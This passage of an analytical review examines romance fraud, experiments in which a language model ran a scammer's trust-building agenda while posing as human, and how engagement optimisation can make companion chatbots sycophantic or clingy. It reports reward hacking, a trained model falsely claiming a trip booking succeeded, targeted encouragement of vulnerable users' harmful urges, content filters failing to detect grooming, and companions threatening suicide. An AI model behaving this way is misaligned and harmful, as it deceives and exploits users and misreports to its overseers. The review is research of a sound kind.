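Among the dating-site users, victims averaged 11.81 on idealisation and the others 9.96, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation in the support-site sample, although that comparison included only 42 people who had not been fooled. These averages are a better guide to the size of the effect than the difference of 0.12 standard deviations that Buchanan and Whitty calculate from their strongest odds ratio for idealisation, 1.25. Their conversion is suited to comparing two groups, but 1.25 is the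 change in the odds for each point on a scale with a standard deviation of about four points, so the result understates the effect.

Even a gap of half a standard deviation is a poor basis for picking out individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen victim would score higher than a randomly chosen non-victim about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The victims also answered after the fraud. Buchanan and Whitty think the idealisation came first, because romantic beliefs were unrelated to how much money victims lost or how distressed they were, but only a study that followed people over time could confirm that order.

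Whitty's *Do You Love Me?* (2018) had a much larger sample of 11,780. Lazarus and colleagues report that its model was a statistically significant predictor of victimhood, but that two results went in the opposite direction from what was expected. Even slight differences can be significant in a sample that large. *Romance Scams*, a paper on electrical brain stimulation, describes the typical victim as a middle-aged, well-educated woman with an impulsive and addictive disposition. Buchanan and Whitty's dating-site sample does not fit that profile well, since about 25% of gay men reported an experience of this kind, compared with 18% of heterosexual men and 14% of heterosexual women.

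Findings on age conflict too. Lazarus and colleagues' review includes a Malaysian study of 280 people that found the highest risk between ages 25 and 45, while *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, reports that fraud in general is especially common among older adults. In *SCAMMED BY LOVE*, Cole (2024) compared age, loneliness and trust with the amount lost by 31 American victims and found only one statistically significant link. With so few people, Cole could have detected only fairly strong links, and without non-victims for comparison, the study cannot show who is more likely to be fooled.

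Circumstances may matter more than personality. In the UK Finance survey that accompanies Carter's argument, almost two in five people who had dated someone they met online in the past year said they were asked for money before meeting in person. More than half of those asked gave or lent it. Some of the requests may have been genuine, but a response this common probably doesn't depend on a rare personality type.

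### A double loss

Whitty and Buchanan call the harm a "double hit", because victims lose both money and a partner. For most of their interviewees, losing the partner was worse, and many compared it to a death. Judy, whose husband had died some years earlier, recognised her disbelief and anger as grief. Some interviewees felt that no later partner could compare. Lucy was in a new relationship but still kept the fake partner's photographs on her phone.

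Most victims blamed themselves, and the people they told often blamed them too, whereas a bereaved person can usually expect sympathy. Rose read in the newspapers that she was a "stupid cow". Betty hid the fraud from her children because she had lost their inheritance, and they stopped speaking to her when she told them part of the story. Only one interviewee's family was supportive enough to help her recover. Counsellors who had never heard of the crime told victims they could do little to help.

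Most interviewees felt depressed, and a few had considered suicide. Some also seemed to have post-traumatic stress, most clearly the three women whom armed men had held captive in Ghana, so the fraud alone does not account for all of the trauma. *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams*, a review that also covers other online frauds, lists the same problems along with anxiety, and attributes the low reporting of romance fraud to embarrassment. A survey of 6,609 people, included in Lazarus and colleagues' review, found that romance fraud had the greatest emotional impact of the frauds compared.

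Buchanan and Whitty's survey roughly separates the distress of losing the relationship from the distress of losing money. They asked 470 people who had fallen for a romance scam to rate their distress from 1 to 7. The 231 who had lost no money averaged 3.55, though some reported severe distress. The 239 who had lost money averaged 5.72, and 40% chose the highest rating. Being deceived in love can therefore cause severe distress even when the victim loses no money, but losing money adds considerably to it.

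In the survey, larger losses went with greater distress (a rank correlation of 0.40), which qualifies a claim from the interviews that the severity of the harm was unrelated to the amount lost. The survey is the better evidence on this point because 20 interviews cannot rule out a correlation of that size. However, it may overstate the average distress, since many respondents had sought out a support site.

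### Signs of dependency to look for

The signs of dependency found in fraud victims can occur without a criminal, so researchers could look for them in users of any product. Each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to look for in a user | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Organising the day around conversations | A new and welcome interest |
| Tolerance | Needing more contact for the same comfort | Finding more uses for the product |
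| Withdrawal | Distress when the product is unavailable | Missing something that really helps |
| Loss of control | Repeatedly trying and failing to cut down | A brief period of stress |
| Reduced involvement | Dropping friends or activities the user valued | Friendships that had already faded |
| Falling enjoyment | Using it as much or more while liking it less | A spell of low mood |
| Persistence | Continuing after concluding that it does harm | No better source of support |

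Loss of control, falling enjoyment and persistence deserve the most weight because they involve a conflict between what people do and what they want or enjoy. Persistence has to be tested differently than in fraud. Vera continued after learning who her partner was, but most companion users already know they are talking to an AI, so the test is whether they continue after learning that the product is harming them.

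Usage records alone cannot identify dependency. A log of Judy's two hours online each night would have looked the same in the happy first weeks and the anxious months that followed. Researchers would have to ask users repeatedly how much they enjoy the product, whether they have tried to use it less, and what they have given up for it.

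## Trust-building by a language model given the fraudster's task

In a scam compound, the worker who wins a victim's trust may have no wish to defraud anyone. In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this work by giving it the trust-building phase of a romance-baiting fraud and comparing it with people doing the same job. None of their informants had described a compound that had fully automated this phase, partly because trafficked workers still cost less than AI, but all 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work.

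### The seven-day experiment

The volunteers came from a university community and affiliated networks. Thirty-two enrolled and 22 finished; the other ten withdrew for lack of time or interest. Those who finished were 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, and most had a degree. The researchers described the project as a study of how people form relationships online. They asked each participant to exchange text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI system whose conversation came mainly from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants believed both were human.

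Both partners followed a seven-day agenda based on fraudsters' manuals and victims' chats, but with different characters and topics. The AI began with small talk, food and childhood memories. Its conversations became more personal on the fourth day, when its character was ill and in low spirits. On the fifth day the character mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh day it asked the participant to install it. The human partner recommended a puzzle app instead. Both apps were harmless, and the conversations stayed platonic.

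The request came late, as it does in staged escalation, but the agenda followed a fixed schedule. A participant who had barely replied all week would still have received the request on day seven, whereas a fraudster would have waited or given up. The experiment therefore tests whether an AI can build trust that leads people to comply, but not whether an AI would adjust its steps to a person's responses.

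At the end, participants rated each partner on a scale from 1 to 5. Overall trust averaged 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human, according to Greenberg's (2026) WIRED article on the study, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*. If participants trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The overall score combines four scales, and the AI scored higher on each.

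| Scale | What participants rated | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether they could confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether the chats left them more positive, connected and less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Whether they trusted the partner online and felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |

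Only the first two differences are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and both concern feeling heard and close. The evidence for an AI advantage is weaker on reliability, which is nearer to trust in the sense of being willing to rely on someone. The connection scale would also suit a companion company's own research, because a high score could describe either a satisfied customer or a victim ready for the next stage of a fraud.

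Ten of the 22 participants (46%) agreed to install the AI's app, and four (18%) agreed to install the human's. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human.

One participant described the AI as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say". Another found its company "almost addictive". A third briefly suspected they were chatting with an AI because the answers were so kind, but dismissed the doubt. This participant wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real" after the reveal.

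Greenberg reports that only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight and compare it with fraud victims who recognise the warning signs only after discovery. Choosing between two familiar partners is also much easier than suspecting one of them without a prompt.

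### How far the results go

The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the experiment. Greenberg reports that the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but in their paper the human partners are people from the lead author's university with six hours of training over two days. They lacked the compound workers' months of practice and the fear of punishment that drives many of those workers. The AI outperformed beginners, and professional fraudsters might have done better.

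The gap in compliance is hard to interpret because the AI and the human used different apps for their requests. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious, but they could have swapped the apps for half the participants. The AI's character asked for help with a project that the participant had already heard about, while the human recommended a puzzle. Some people may have agreed to the AI's request as a favour and declined the human's because they do not like puzzles.

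The numbers are also small. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant but report no test of it. Each participant received both requests, so the test depends on the people who agreed to only one. If all four who accepted the human's app also accepted the AI's, then six people agreed only to the AI's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If just one of the four refused the AI's request, the figure rises to 7%.

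Other features of the design probably raised compliance with both partners. Both introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants reason to think a download was safe. People who found the conversations dull could drop out, and nearly a third of enrollees left. Installing a free app also risks far less than sending savings to a stranger. The researchers suggest that their participants knew more about technology than typical fraud victims, so the danger to others may be greater. That is possible, but participants who trust a university study may also be easier to persuade than strangers on a dating site.

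A narrower result still holds despite these problems. An AI kept up a warm relationship for a week with people who thought it was human, and nearly half of them then did a small favour for it. That finding does not depend on how good the human partners were.

### Closeness without a fraudster's agenda

Gressel and colleagues removed the fraudster from the conversation but still supplied a fraudster's plan. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did not instruct their AI to win anyone's trust. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model, to invent six students and answer a list of questions as each of them.

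The 492 participants, students at German universities, spent about 15 minutes taking turns with a partner to answer the same questions. They didn't know that the partner's answers had been written in advance, either by the AI or by other students. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

When participants thought the partner was human and the questions were personal, closeness averaged 4.48 for the AI's answers and 3.85 for the students' answers. With small talk, the students' answers scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but not statistically significantly so. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that human partners would create more closeness overall, with the greatest advantage on personal questions.

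The researchers attribute the AI's lead to self-disclosure. Its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people than the students' answers did, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who used more of these words. The correlation was modest (0.24), and the comparison of styles rests on only 12 sets of answers, six from the AI and six from students. Six different students might have been more forthcoming. Still, the researchers hadn't asked the AI to disclose more than a person would, and they kept their instructions minimal so that its answers would stay close to its default style. The plan for creating closeness was in the questions, which came from a procedure that psychologists designed for that purpose.

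Kleinert and colleagues also told some participants that their partner was an AI, which lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72. Among those who knew they were reading an AI's answers, closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation. This result is more directly relevant to companion products than the seven-day experiment, since most companion users know they are talking to an AI.

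However, closeness after 15 minutes is much less than attachment, and the study excluded people with mental health problems, who matter in any assessment of AI companions. The study also does not show that closeness turns into trust. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half the participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to compare the groups.

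### Attention and frequent contact

Gressel and colleagues suggest that the AI succeeded in their experiment because it came across as an attentive listener and because it kept seeking conversation. After a long silence, the system sent a light check-in unless the participant seemed to have finished for the day.

Participants' comments support the first explanation. The share of messages supports the second less strongly, because a partner who writes more often will usually get more replies. Greenberg reports that the researchers read the imbalance as a sign that participants preferred the AI, but it partly reflects how persistent the AI was. To separate the two, they would have needed to test a version of the AI that was equally attentive but never wrote first.

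In the German study, however, participants felt closer to their partners even though the partners' answers had been prepared before the participants typed anything. Attentive replies may therefore be more important for keeping a relationship going than for starting one.

Companion products also sell attention and frequent contact. A user who opens an app after a bad day is paying for patience and interest, and may welcome a check-in message the next morning. In a romance fraud, the same behaviour prepares the victim for a request. Both the user and the victim may feel better for it at the time, as many of Whitty's interviewees did. The finding that an AI can do the fraudster's trust-building therefore supports the comparison with companion products only in part. It shows that an AI has this ability and that the ability overlaps with an ordinary service, but it gives no reason to think that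 the service leads to exploitation.

### What content filters can see

Gressel and colleagues also found that leading commercial models could be made to pose as human despite their makers' safeguards. They then tested whether content filters, which developers use to screen messages, would detect a romance-baiting conversation before anyone mentioned an investment.

For ethical reasons, the researchers used generated dialogues instead of sending real victims' chats to outside companies. A language model wrote 250 week-long dialogues containing tactics from a fraudster's manual, such as tailored flattery, an invented tragedy and dreams of a shared future. Three specialists reviewed 40% of these dialogues. The researchers also generated 250 tax-scam dialogues, 250 shopping-scam dialogues and 250 ordinary chats. If a filter flagged any single message, the whole dialogue counted as flagged.

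| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

None of the three filters detected the grooming in any of the romance-baiting dialogues. They did flag some dialogues, but every flag was a false alarm. One filter, for example, classified "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

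Llama Guard's result is the most informative, because that filter caught most of the other scams. The OpenAI and Google tools look mainly for abusive language and missed every kind of fraud, so their failure here is weak evidence about romance-baiting in particular. OpenAI's 18.8%, compared with 0.4% for ordinary chats, may not be even a partial success, because each romance-baiting dialogue had 210 to 350 turns, which gave the filter many chances to make a mistake.

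Other researchers can repeat this test with the code and dialogues that Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) describe in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*. They cannot repeat the trust experiment this way because the team withheld its AI system to prevent misuse.

Anthropic told Greenberg that the experiment did not reflect its current safeguards. In the company's simulated romance scams, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, responded appropriately in 97% of cases. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the appeal for money, rather than the friendly phase alone. If so, the figure is compatible with the experiment's result, because a request to invest is a sign of fraud that a model can recognise.

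Filters fail on the friendly phase because each message is harmless on its own. A fraudster, a companion app and a devoted spouse could all write "eat something, I'll be here when you get back", so the words do not reveal what the sender hopes to gain. The researchers used existing filters, none built for this task, and did not include conversations from companion products, so the test does not rule out that a program could tell grooming from companionship.

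Purpose-built detectors have had some success. In *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026), a language model sorted messages using Whitty's stages and labelled 43 of 58 grooming messages correctly without seeing the surrounding conversation. But its list of stages did not include an honest relationship, so it would also have given a scam label to an affectionate message from a real partner. For *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) also used only scam conversations, drawing all 11,573 from people's reports. They found that current models pick up some cues but struggle to follow how manipulation develops from one turn to the next.

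In a later paper, *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) argue that defences should look for patterns of behaviour over long periods instead of relying on single messages. One pattern they had already proposed is rapid intimacy followed by a shift to discussing money. That would help to identify a fraud once money comes up, but in the weeks before then, the transcript may contain only messages that a good companion would also write.

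The same limit applies to anyone judging a companion product from its chat logs, because warm messages neither show grooming nor rule it out. An investigator would also need to know which measures the company used to choose the product's behaviour and what the company gained when users became attached.

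## How optimising for retention could produce escalation without a plan

A message such as "don't go yet, I get lonely without you" could reach a user because a designer scripted it, because another user wrote a clingy character, or because training favoured such messages. The transcript would look the same in each case, and only some of these routes involve optimisation, so clingy messages do not show that tuning for retention caused them.

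### How clinging gets into a product

The simplest route to escalation is deliberate design. Three of the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues evaluated have relationship levels, and users of one, Paradot, earn "relationship points" to move up. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, found relationship levels in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also has "streaks" that unlock special clothing for the character. Designers can also write a character's personality into the model's instructions. According to 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas*, Grok's website exposed such instructions for several characters, including a romantic one called Ani. A company that scripts the stages of a relationship has a plan, so these cases are little evidence of escalation without one.

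Users also create chatbots for others to talk to on Character.AI, and *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that relationship drama with male characters was among the most popular themes. The boyfriends and husbands ranged from supportive to jealous and abusive, and some were clingy. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) quotes a description of one possessive character who "never lets you leave the apartment". Many users presumably choose these characters because they enjoy the drama, as readers of dark romance novels do. Optimisation would be involved only if the platform promoted whichever characters held people's attention longest.

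Language models can also learn to cling by imitating human writing in which lovers beg each other to stay. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts that Microsoft's Bing search chatbot told a New York Times columnist in 2023 that it loved him. Microsoft was building a search tool, so imitation is a more plausible explanation than tuning for romance. A company can still choose what its model imitates. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, trained its chatbot on novels because ordinary conversations had produced "bland and uninteresting responses" (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*).

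The other two routes are the forms of engagement optimisation described earlier: A/B testing, which compares versions of a product on groups of users, and training the model on users' reactions. Over many rounds, training can produce behaviour that nobody wrote or requested.

These routes can combine. A model might imitate a pleading message from a novel, training might make such messages more frequent, and the version that sends them might then do better in an A/B test. The product could end up pleading without anyone at the company deciding that it should, though this doesn't settle whether the company is at fault.

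### A toy model of when to press

A small model with invented numbers shows how optimising for visits could favour an escalating schedule. Each day that a user opens the app, the product can either press them to stay or leave them alone. Pressure lowers a new user's probability of returning the next day from 0.90 to 0.80, but raises an attached user's from 0.95 to 0.99. Each time a new user returns, they have a 0.1 probability of becoming attached. Attached users stay attached, and anyone who misses a day never comes back.

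An attached user who returns with probability *p* makes 1/(1 − *p*) visits on average. That is 20 visits if left alone and 100 if pressed. For a new user, let *N* be the expected number of visits, including today's. If the product never presses anyone:

*N* = 1 + 0.90 × (0.9*N* + 0.1 × 20)

The 1 is today's visit. With probability 0.90 the user returns, either still new (0.9) or newly attached (0.1). Solving the equation gives 14.7 visits. If the product always presses:

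*N* = 1 + 0.80 × (0.9*N* + 0.1 × 100)

This gives 32.1 visits. If it presses only after the user has become attached:

*N* = 1 + 0.90 × (0.9*N* + 0.1 × 100)

The answer is now 52.6. Waiting works better because early pressure drives away people who might have become attached. About 47% of users eventually become attached if the product waits, compared with 29% if it presses from the start. Those 47% account for nine-tenths of all visits under the waiting policy.

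The best policy resembles a romance fraudster's schedule, with an undemanding start followed by pressure once the target shows attachment. It has three of the four marks of staged escalation: a fixed order, steps that each depend on the last one succeeding, and a late demand. It lacks the fourth, a return to grooming after a refusal, because in the model a user who refuses has already left. The policy maximises only the number of visits, and the model includes no money, lies or wish to exploit anyone.

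The result depends heavily on how attached users react to pressure. If pressure lowers their probability of returning from 0.99 to 0.90, a pressed attached user makes only 10 visits on average, and the company does best by never pressing anyone.

| Policy | Expected visits if pressed attached users return at 0.99 | Expected visits if they return at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Never press | 14.7 | 14.7 |
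| Always press | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| Press only after attachment | 52.6 | 10.0 |

Pressing attached users increases visits only if their return rate when pressed is above 0.95, the rate at which they return when left alone. Just above that rate, the gain is small. At 0.96, pressing only after attachment yields 17.1 visits. The model also holds return rates constant, although a companion's appeal can decline over weeks of use.

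In this model, a system that optimised only for next-day visits could find the best schedule, provided it could tell new users from attached ones. Leaving new users alone and pressing attached users both raise the chance of a visit the next day.

Without that ability, a short test could mislead the company. With a steady flow of new users and no pressure, about 64% of each day's visitors would be attached. Pressing everyone would lower the next-day return rate from 93.2% to 92.2%, so the company would reject pressure after a one-day test, even though always pressing produces more than twice as many visits per user as never pressing.

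### Rewarding replies that users like

Chai's experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they are a rare public record of a companion company tuning its product for retention. Its chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, then chose the reply users were most likely to respond well to. This made conversations up to 70% longer. Irvine and colleagues also ran a 30-day test of three versions of the second model, each trained to predict a different reaction. The changes below are relative to a chatbot without a second model.

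| Reaction the model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have done more to bring them back than prolonging conversations did. The version that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 17% longer, and the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. The paper's summary, however, presents the 70% gain in length as leading to the retention gain of more than 30%.

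The test supports one part of the argument for unplanned escalation, that choosing replies by users' immediate reactions can change how many of them return a month later. It does not show that the replies became clingy or that the users became dependent, since Chai measured only conversation length, return visits, requests for a new reply and star ratings. People may have come back because the stories were better. Conversation length can also change for reasons unrelated to attachment. For example, adding a one-second delay before each reply cut it by 3%.

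Meta went further and trained the model itself on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta AI, the company's assistant. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of messages, but the researchers chose them partly because they were linked to retention. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day feedback given as hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

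The researchers trained three versions of the model, giving hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger weight alongside helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the largest weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none, although the share of messages with a heart rose only from 0.1% to 0.128%. Among the ten most common uses, the gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies had also become more cheerful, and the researchers think this made them more engaging.

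But the model didn't become clingy. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Sometimes it said goodbye repeatedly to people who had given no sign of leaving. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training had rewarded the model for ending conversations. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

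If Meta had rewarded the number of further messages instead, the same method might well have produced a model that avoided saying goodbye. Knowing that a company "optimises for engagement" is therefore not enough to predict whether its product will discourage users from leaving, because that depends on what users were doing when they gave the signal it rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

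The best-documented case of these methods producing unwanted behaviour is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its A/B test did not reveal the problem, because the small group who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released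 the update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, add that retention played a part. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going.

Training on feedback had therefore helped to produce a behaviour that OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged, and the A/B test favoured the version that had it. This is good evidence that optimisation can make a product more ingratiating without anyone planning it, but much weaker evidence of escalation. Neither account describes a staged process, in which the model is restrained with new users and becomes more insistent as they grow attached. OpenAI did find that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes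 made sycophancy worse, which could let it grow over a relationship, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

ChatGPT's most vocal users complained of absurd flattery as soon as the update reached everyone. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. But vocal users may not be typical, and the people in the A/B test had kept returning. The complaints led OpenAI to act, but they do not show that flattery would have reduced retention.

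*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why users might reward this behaviour. The researchers first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did when answering similar requests for advice. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of messages. According to the study's 2025 preprint, one version of the AI was told to treat the user's behaviour as justified, and the other to treat it as unjustified.

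Participants who talked to the approving AI rated themselves as more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A single validating conversation can thus build trust and encourage a return visit. A company that trained on either result would not need to look weeks ahead.

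The 13% probably overstates how much flattery adds to an ordinary good answer, because the flattering AI was compared with one that told people they were wrong. The researchers did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured whether people intended to return, but did not check whether they actually did. The experiment explains why approval might win an A/B test against criticism, but does not show that it would beat tactful and balanced advice.

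OpenAI has since had commercial reasons to care about warmth. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, a less validating model, and some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before year's end. The company says it tracks return visits because they show that the product is useful. They can show that, but HH had also done well on this measure.

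### Treating vulnerable users differently

In the toy model, the best schedule treats attached users differently from new ones. An experiment suggests that training on user feedback can produce that kind of distinction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on conversations with users simulated by another language model.

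In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. The background descriptions of this minority implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged their urges while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers had not told the model to treat anyone differently, but doing so earned it the highest reward.

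Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to prevent the behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. In another setting, the chatbot failed to book a trip and learned to claim that it had succeeded. When the researchers used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

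Ordinary safety tests would probably miss a problem confined to so few users. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users can look healthy even when the model treats a small group very differently. The same concern applies to a companion app's retention figures if only a minority of its users are attached.

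Williams and colleagues decided in advance that vulnerable users would reward harmful replies. Training clearly exploited this weakness in their experiment, but they did not test how often real people respond this way. They argue that the result is relevant even if only a small fraction do.

The experiment also distinguished people by how they were described at a single moment, whereas escalation requires a product to change how it treats the same person over time. Someone who grows dependent over several months leaves signs of it in their messages and in the product's memory of them, and may come to resemble the dependent users in the experiment. A model trained this way could then give that person good advice in January and harmful encouragement in June, with no plan connecting the two. The experiment makes this outcome more credible, but Williams and colleagues did not follow any simulated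 user over months.

### From single conversations to weeks

A more serious objection is that most training scores short exchanges, whereas a romance fraud takes weeks or months. The toy model only partly answers this, by showing that a system can learn *when* to press by looking one day ahead. It doesn't show that a system can learn to groom a victim as a fraudster does, because it assumes that attachment appears at a fixed rate.

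Foresight matters once the model includes grooming. Suppose early declarations of affection lower a newcomer's probability of returning from 0.90 to 0.88 but double a returning user's chance of becoming attached, from 0.1 to 0.2. With pressure after attachment, this raises the expected number of visits from 52.6 to 62.8. But a company that tested the declarations for a single day would see only a loss and drop them. To find such a strategy, an automatic system would have to connect a small loss now with a gain weeks later.

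Current methods struggle to learn from outcomes that arrive weeks later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this a credit-assignment problem: it is hard to work out which of many earlier replies deserves the credit, so training tends to follow immediate and plentiful signals. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, the process became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase beyond what they saw with one or two. Han and colleagues also caution that retention is much harder to model than hearts.

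These difficulties may not last. Han and colleagues name retention as a future target for training. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a workaround already available to recommendation systems, using the image-sharing site Pinterest. Pinterest's engineers search records of users' later behaviour for actions that indicate long-term value, such as saving or downloading an image, and train the system on those. A companion company could in principle do the same with early signs of attachment, such as a user confiding a secret. It would then be rewarding attachment directly, and the system would not need to look weeks ahead. But recommending images is much simpler than conducting a relationship, so Pinterest's method shows only that delayed goals can have usable short-term substitutes.

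The usual remedy for sycophancy could also do harm. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If a company measures long-term satisfaction by return visits, giving it more weight makes grooming more profitable. Anderson and colleagues propose measures such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, which a product could not satisfy merely by being hard to leave.

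Escalation over weeks may also happen without any learned strategy, because users can escalate on their own. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with tasks such as work assignments or planning and gradually moved on to personal advice, venting and intimate disclosure. One noticed the change only when a conversation upset them, and said, "I don't think I actually realized it was happening."

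In these cases, reliance could have grown even if the chatbot was equally warm and available every day, with each disclosure making the next one easier. Vecchione and colleagues attribute the growing reliance partly to design features such as constant validation and partly to gaps in mental health care. They did not compare products tuned in different ways, so their interviews cannot show how much optimisation contributed. They also recruited only people who used AI for support at least once a week, which excluded anyone who had tried it and stopped.

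Pressuring users may also fail to benefit a company, even one that can train over weeks. For example, farewell messages that urge users to stay can increase churn. If attached users react the same way, the second version of the toy model applies, and a system trained on retention would learn not to pressure them.

No published study appears to show a deployed chat product learning a plan that spans weeks. The nearest evidence is that live products have been tuned on immediate reactions and, separately, that a simulated model treated vulnerable users differently. A company could test for the combination by giving versions of its model from before and after retention training the same message from users with different histories. If only the later version pressed harder when the history showed attachment, that would be strong evidence that the training had taught it to do so.

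## How companion products deepen a relationship and resist its end

Some users of companion products receive clinging messages, whatever the cause. The evidence comes from users' accounts of relationships that lasted months, and from researchers who opened the apps, said goodbye and recorded the reply. The accounts are more useful for understanding how a relationship changes over time, and the goodbye tests for estimating how common one kind of behaviour is.

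### What users describe

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people, aged 18 to 26 and from seven countries, for about an hour each. Ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study draws on chat records as well as memory.

In several cases the AI made the first romantic move. One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, noticed that an AI-written essay ended with thanks to "my human partner". When she asked what that meant, the AI asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. A Character.AI user's companion took her to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed. Chen and Hiniker call this manufacturing intimacy, a term they also apply to constant validation. When a user of an app called BIMOBIMO said that she gave up easily, her companion called this "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement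 more often.

Companions also asked users for care. A woman who used the app Maoxiang told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did. When a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, so within two messages the conversation had moved from his tiredness to the AI's supposed fear.

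Companions more routinely coaxed users to stay. They ended turn after turn with a question, even when the user had reached a natural stopping point. When one man told his Grok companion that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to describe the feeling. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app began to doubt her decision during the farewell conversation. When she logged in again years later, the companion said it had missed her.

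Two Character.AI users described possessive companions. One user's companion acted jealous when she mentioned her boyfriend, so she started calling him "my boy best friend". While she was visiting her boyfriend, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and telling her "I could be better". The other user's companion criticised her dress before a party and threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. She knew he was not real, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

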